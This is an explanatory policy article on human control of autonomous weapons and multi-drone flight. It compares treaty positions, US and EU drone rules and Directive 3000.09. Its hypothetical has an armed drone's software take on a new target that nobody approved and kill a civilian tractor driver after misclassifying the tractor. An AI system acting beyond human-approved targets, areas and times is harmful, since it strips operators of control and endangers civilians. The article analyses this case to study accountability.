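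Human Rights Watch wants a new treaty that bans some autonomous weapons and regulates the rest. The International Committee of the Red Cross has taken a similar position since 2021. It would ban autonomous weapons that target people or have effects people cannot adequately predict, and limit the others to certain targets, places and periods.

Russia has argued that existing humanitarian law is sufficient. The United States has preferred national policies and non-binding commitments over a treaty, partly because it thinks no single standard of human control suits every weapon. China has supported a ban, but only on weapons that nobody can stop once they have started. A drone with a working abort button might therefore fall outside the ban China supports and still violate the limits the Red Cross wants.

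The UN's New Agenda for Peace had set 2026 as the target for a binding treaty on autonomous weapons. In July, four months before the review conference that was due to receive the experts' report, Just Security reported modest progress on a draft text but no agreement on the main aims, partly because governments still defined these weapons differently. The talks had therefore given operators no binding international rule on how much human control a weapon needs, though the existing law of war still applied.

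### What the American and Chinese leaders were said to have agreed

Presidents Trump and Xi discussed AI in Shenzhen in November 2026. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said they had agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI, Voice of America reported that month. No written statement released after the talks included that agreement. In China's account, which Catherine Thorbecke quoted in December, the two countries should keep AI "always under human control".

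Without a text, it isn't clear what the agreement would require. "Involved" could mean that an operator approves each strike, or only that a commander starts the mission. The Swedish test, which people only set up and started, would satisfy just the looser meaning. Bessent's account is evidence that the leaders discussed a common principle, but operators can't derive a rule from it.

### Civil flights

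Part 107, the American rules for small commercial drones, allows a remote pilot to be in charge of only one aircraft at a time. The FAA can waive this limit for operators who show that they can fly several safely. A company that wants one person to fly A and B at the same time to photograph three bridges therefore needs a waiver, although that person could legally fly them one after the other.

In August 2025 the FAA proposed Part 108, a set of rules for flights beyond the pilot's view. Companies would no longer need a waiver of the one-aircraft limit for each such operation. Responsibility would move from an individual pilot to the company, which would need a permit or a certificate. The company would appoint an operations supervisor with overall responsibility, and flight coordinators would oversee highly automated aircraft and step in when necessary.

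The FAA's proposed rule would allow a company delivering parcels under a permit to have up to 100 active aircraft. The limit applies to the company's fleet and doesn't mean that one coordinator can safely oversee 100 drones. The FAA took public comments until October 2025 and reopened comments on some points in early 2026. Because the final rule can differ from the proposal, companies can't rely on this limit when they decide how many people to employ.

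The European Union sorts drone flights by risk. For a flight that fits neither the lowest-risk category nor a standard scenario, the operator has to assess the dangers and apply to the national aviation authority. The authority can authorize one pilot to oversee several aircraft under conditions suited to that operation. This process is closer to the American waivers than to the general permission in Part 108, and it lets the authority consider how much attention a particular mission requires.

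Civil guidelines also cover the software itself. Grosvenor and colleagues summarize American and European guidance on machine learning in aviation, which has an independent monitor check a learned component, sets hard limits on it and keeps a human on the loop. Software that meets this standard could still send one person more requests than they can answer, so the guidance does not replace rules on the number of aircraft per operator.

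### When nobody approved the allocation

In a harder case, one operator directs four armed drones against a column of tanks, which the operator has selected as a target group. At 14:00, headquarters orders the operator to attack a missile launcher on another road first. The operator raises the launcher's priority and approves the change. In the new auction, drone C takes the launcher and drone D takes over C's part of the column, but nobody approves D's new task. D gets there at 14:30 instead of 14:10, and by then the tanks have scattered into a village. D hits a tractor that its software has misclassified as a tank, killing the driver.

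The first issue under Directive 3000.09 is whether D still had a human-selected target. Just Security discusses a similar case, in which a swarm sets out to attack a particular tank formation and finds that the formation has broken up. It says that searching for the individual tanks would arguably break the chain of human judgment, and that it is unclear whether or how the commander who approved the original target would be responsible. If the search counts as selecting new targets, D was acting as an autonomous weapon, and someone should have obtained the required senior approval or confirmed that an exemption applied.

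Under the time limit, if the operator intended an attack at about 14:10, D should also have stopped or asked before attacking 20 minutes later. Under the directive, the driver's death would be an unintended engagement. The directive lists human error, software errors and poor interaction between people and machines among the causes of failure. It requires everyone who authorizes, directs or operates the weapon to take appropriate care, but doesn't specify how to divide the blame among them.

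The law of war requires attackers to take feasible precautions to verify their targets and spare civilians. Courts judge people by what they knew and intended, so it would be difficult to convict an operator who reasonably believed that the drones would attack only the column. A commander can also be responsible for crimes by subordinates, but software cannot commit a crime. The state may be liable for an unlawful attack even if no individual is guilty. Critics of autonomous weapons call this lack of individual responsibility an accountability gap.

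The other rules would lead investigators to different questions:

| Framework | What investigators would need to find out |
|---|---|
| Senate committee's draft | Could the operator see D's new task and stop it, and did the system record why D took it? |
| House committee's draft | Did the software that divided the tasks meet the directive's requirements? |
| Red Cross proposal | Were D's targets, area and time narrow enough for people to predict its effects? |
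| Bessent's account of the Shenzhen talks | Was a human involved? There is no standard for how much. |

Civil aviation rules assign responsibility more simply. If two parcel drones swap deliveries after a change of priority and one injures a cyclist, Part 107 makes the remote pilot in command directly responsible for the flight, whether or not the pilot approved the swap. Under the proposed Part 108, investigators would look first at the company, its supervisor and its procedures. A rule can therefore assign responsibility for a swap that nobody approved, even if nobody had a fair chance to prevent the accident.

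Those who think the operator still exercised human judgment in the tank case can point out that he or she chose the targets and knew the drones would divide them among themselves. Commanders have always left such details to others. An officer who orders a platoon to take a hill doesn't approve each soldier's route, but is still responsible for the order.

*We Shot the Wrong People* (Ramos, 2026) gives an example from Afghanistan in 2009. Ramos, who led a Ranger platoon, authorized snipers and a machine-gun team to fire after both reported enemy movement. They fired on the wrong location, and two Rangers were wounded. Ramos immediately told the commander that the decision and the responsibility were Ramos's own.

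Ramos nevertheless opposes letting machines make such decisions in close ground combat. Software could have combined the reports and flagged contradictions, but Ramos thinks it can only calculate probabilities, while soldiers also infer intentions from context. Ramos accepts that autonomous weapons may work at high altitude or on the open ocean, where the surroundings are simpler. Since every human report was wrong, the story is better evidence that people can take responsibility for mistakes than that they make fewer of them.

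The operator of the four drones is also in a weaker position than Ramos, who decided on that particular attack. The operator may not have known that D had a new task. Even if the operator takes responsibility afterwards, nobody had judged whether D should attack at 14:30.

There are too many possible allocations for an operator to approve each one in advance. With four drones and six tanks, there are 6 × 5 × 4 × 3 = 360 ways to give each drone a different tank. But the operator can approve conditions that apply to all 360: the drones may attack only the tanks in this column, only on this stretch of road, and only before 14:15. If the planner treats these as hard constraints, it doesn't matter much which drone takes which tank. These constraints would have made D turn away, and the driver would have lived.

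If the operator approved only a higher priority for the launcher, with no such limits and no preview of what D would do, the claim that human judgment was preserved is much weaker. But the operator may not have been able to do better. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Hands on the Trigger* (2026) argues that the conditions for meaningful oversight are largely fixed once the military has fielded a system. If the order format has no field for an expiry time and the display doesn't show reassignments, the operator can't add them during the mission. An investigation would then also have to examine the officials who bought the system and approved it for use.
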